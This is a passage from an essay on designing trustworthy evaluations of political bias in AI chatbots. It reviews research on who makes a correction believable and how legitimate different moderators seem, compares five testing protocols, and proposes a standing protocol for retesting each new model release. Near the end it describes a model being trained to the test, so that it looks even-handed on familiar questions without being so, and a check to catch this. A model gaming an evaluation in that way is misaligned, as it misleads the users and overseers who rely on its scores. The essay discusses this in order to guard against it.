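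A well-known experiment found a similar result with the rumor that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide who received care. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, people in both parties were far more likely to reject the rumor after reading a Republican politician's denial, and this was still true a week later. A Democrat's denial did not work as well.

By contrast, the British study *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) reports that fact checks temporarily changed people's beliefs, but that who issued the correction made little difference overall. One exception was supporters of leaving the European Union, who were unlikely to change their minds when the correction came from *The Guardian*, a left-leaning newspaper.

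On balance, the camps should let the losing side present the joint finding. An accuser has no obvious motive to announce that the chatbot was even-handed, whereas people would expect someone who doubted the accusation to say so. This arrangement has no downside, even if it turns out to add only a little credibility.

### Trust in the method and the scorers

A careful method alone may not impress many people. The earlier registered report on whether preregistration increases trust was inconclusive. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), also a registered report, covered 7,800 Americans and found that liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did. Short interventions meant to strengthen trust had little effect, according to AlphaGalileo's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science*.

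Choosing a host that conservatives like may not help much either. PsyPost's *How political leanings can skew perceptions of academic findings* describes an experiment that attributed research to a liberal or a conservative university. Liberals found unwelcome research less credible when it came from a conservative university, but the university made little difference to conservatives.

There is better evidence about who should judge disputed material. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to rate panels that decide whether online posts are harmfully misleading. They told people to suppose that they disagreed with the panel's decision, which is the situation that a losing camp's supporters would be in. These are the approximate average ratings on a seven-point scale:

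| Who decides | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| 30 ordinary people, politically balanced, who pass a knowledge test and discuss the posts | 4.15 |
| Three ordinary people, politically balanced, without a test or discussion | 3.61 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

In a mid-2023 survey about content moderation, people rated the head of the company about as legitimate as a coin flip. This suggests they may not accept bias scores that companies publish about their own models, though moderating content is a different job from testing a chatbot. Algorithms also rated low, so people may object to LLM judges too, but they may have become more used to AI since the survey.

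The arrangement suggested earlier, with 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans reading each sampled answer, looks sensible given these ratings. Larger panels would not win much more trust, because a panel of 3,000 scored no better than one of 30. Discussion made almost no difference to the small, politically balanced panels, so readers can score answers alone. Republicans preferred the best panels of ordinary people to the best experts, while Democrats preferred the experts, so the camps could use ordinary readers to judge perceived slant and add experts for factual questions.

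None of this shows whether the public would believe a joint study of AI bias. The camps could find out cheaply by showing each of a few thousand people an invented result, attributed at random to the AI company, a university team or a joint team. Half the people in each group should see a result that their political side would dislike.

### Comparing five protocols

Someone who reads that a chatbot is biased will rarely have a joint study to consult. The table compares five common or possible ways of testing a model by how well each guards against six threats. The ratings and times are rough judgments about a typical example of each protocol.

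| | Company's own test | Independent audit | Preregistered study by one team | Scoring by readers of both parties | Joint registered report with several analysis teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked questions | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Good |
| Biased scorers | Weak | Partial | Weak | Good | Good |
| Flexible analysis | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Good |
| Conflict of interest | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Good |
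| Training to the test | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Good |
| Out-of-date results | Good | Good | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Likely time | Days | Days to weeks | Months | Weeks to months | A year or more |

A company can run its own test quickly because it already has the model, the questions and the judge, but outsiders should be careful with the results for the same reason. When a new model scores better than the old one, they cannot tell whether it treats politics more fairly or has just become better at the test. Hickok interviewed more than 20 people who buy technology for governments, and they all agreed that someone independent should evaluate AI systems. A company's test is most believable when the company reports an unflattering result, as OpenAI did about strongly worded liberal questions.

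Using an auditor independent of the company removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but such an auditor isn't necessarily neutral. The Washington Post was independent of OpenAI, and its 30-word limit still had a large effect on the result. In an article for Forum AI, Andrew Hall argued that auditors should also be independent of the government, because letting officials rule on particular AI answers would be a step toward state control of information. This is a good reason not to leave the final verdict to a federal agency, even one that tests models competently.

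Preregistration makes it harder for a single team to change its analysis, but the team can still register one-sided questions, so someone judging such a study should read the questions before the statistics.

Using readers from both parties solves the problem of biased scorers but does little to fix other flaws in a study. If the questions are loaded, even thousands of readers can accurately report only how slanted the answers to those questions look. The joint study rates well on scoring only because it also uses readers from both parties.

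One weakness of the joint registered report, not shown in the table, is that opponents may agree only on a narrow test, as happened in the study of political rigidity. A single team can choose its own test, and will sometimes pick an important one that its opponents would have vetoed.

Costs are harder to compare because few testers publish theirs. The $50,000 to $150,000 that David Rozado and Philip Tetlock requested for their audit of political bias is a useful guide to what a large audit costs. Paying the readers may be a fairly small expense. In 2015, Elliott and colleagues paid volunteers 75 cents for about six and a half minutes, or roughly $7 an hour. At twice that rate, 900 people reading for 20 minutes each would cost about $4,200. A representative sample would cost more, and most of a joint study's budget would go to the people who plan, run and argue about it.

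For everyday purposes, the best balance of effort and rigor is probably an audit in which an opponent chooses half the questions and the auditor publishes the plan before the run. It would take weeks instead of a year and protect against cherry-picked questions much better than an ordinary audit. A federal agency considering canceling a contract should want more, because the company will challenge every choice it had no part in.

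### Models change faster than papers appear

The best objection to joint studies is that their results will describe models that hardly anyone still uses. Ordinary research is already too slow. Martel and colleagues surveyed people in July and August 2023 and published about 21 months later, in May 2025, without having to negotiate with opponents. By comparison, the Post tested GPT-5.5 in June 2026, and OpenAI had released two successors by the end of September.

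A late result can still be useful. The camps might learn, for example, that short answers look much more slanted than long ones, which could also be true of later models. But they would have to test those models to know, and a buyer who must choose a chatbot this month cannot do much with a result about last year's models.

Advocates of joint studies can reply that most of the delay comes from work the camps need to do only once. Collecting thousands of answers takes days, but agreeing on the claim, the scoring and the smallest difference that matters takes much longer. None of these has to change when a company releases a new model, so the camps could agree on a standing protocol, a fixed design that the arbiter reruns on each release.

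The first run would be a full registered report with several analysis teams. Later runs would reuse the teams' code and follow a timetable such as this:

| Days after release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The next state lottery draw selects 700 pairs of requests from the approved pool |
| 4–6 | The arbiter collects the model's answers |
| 7–16 | Readers from both parties score a sample, and the arbiter checks the LLM judge against them |
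| 17–21 | The arbiter runs the agreed analyses, and each camp writes a short comment |
| 22 | The arbiter publishes everything |

If a model stays in use for three months, people would have its result for more than two of those months. Journal review would be too slow for these updates, so they would appear on the study's own website. The website should include a note that the journal reviewed the method but not each new result.

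### What could go wrong with a standing protocol

The arbiter would run out of questions, because a pair is no longer secret once it has been sent to a company's servers. The pool of 1,500 suggested earlier would last for only two runs. Four runs a year would need 2,800 fresh pairs, with all the companies tested on the same draw. If checking a pair takes one minute and both camps approve 70% of the pairs they see, each camp would spend about 17 hours on every run, which is tedious but manageable for a few people.

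Companies could also learn what kind of question to expect. To check for this, the arbiter could add 200 old pairs to each run and compare the results with those from the 700 new pairs. A model that is even-handed on the old pairs but not on the new ones has probably learned the test. This check would catch only large gaps, because the comparison has a margin of error of about 5 points. The verdict should rest on the new pairs alone.

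Frequent testing also produces some misleading results by chance. If three companies each release four models a year, there will be 12 tests a year. Even if every model treated both parties alike, each would have a 10% chance of an uncertain result, so there would be about one uncertain result a year. The accusers will be tempted to present it as a warning sign. A model with a bias of exactly 5 points would have a 5% chance of passing, and its maker would advertise the pass. The camps can deal with both problems by publishing each new result next to all the earlier ones for the same company.

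The protocol will become outdated as new disputes arise and parties change their positions, and people may start using chatbots in ways the original questions don't cover. An annual review could add topics and replace participants who have lost interest. Any change should apply only to unreleased models, so that a camp can't rewrite the rules after losing. If a whole camp leaves and no respected person will take its place, the arbiter should stop calling later runs a joint study.

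A standing protocol would also make the camps' beliefs more informative. A pass by one version is evidence about the next, though weaker evidence than testing the next version itself. Suppose an accuser drops to 60% confidence that the spring model is biased after it passes, then returns to 90% for the summer model. The accuser should explain what changed. A rewritten system prompt or different training would be a good reason. If the accuser can't point to a change like that, the earlier drop to 60% probably wasn't sincere.
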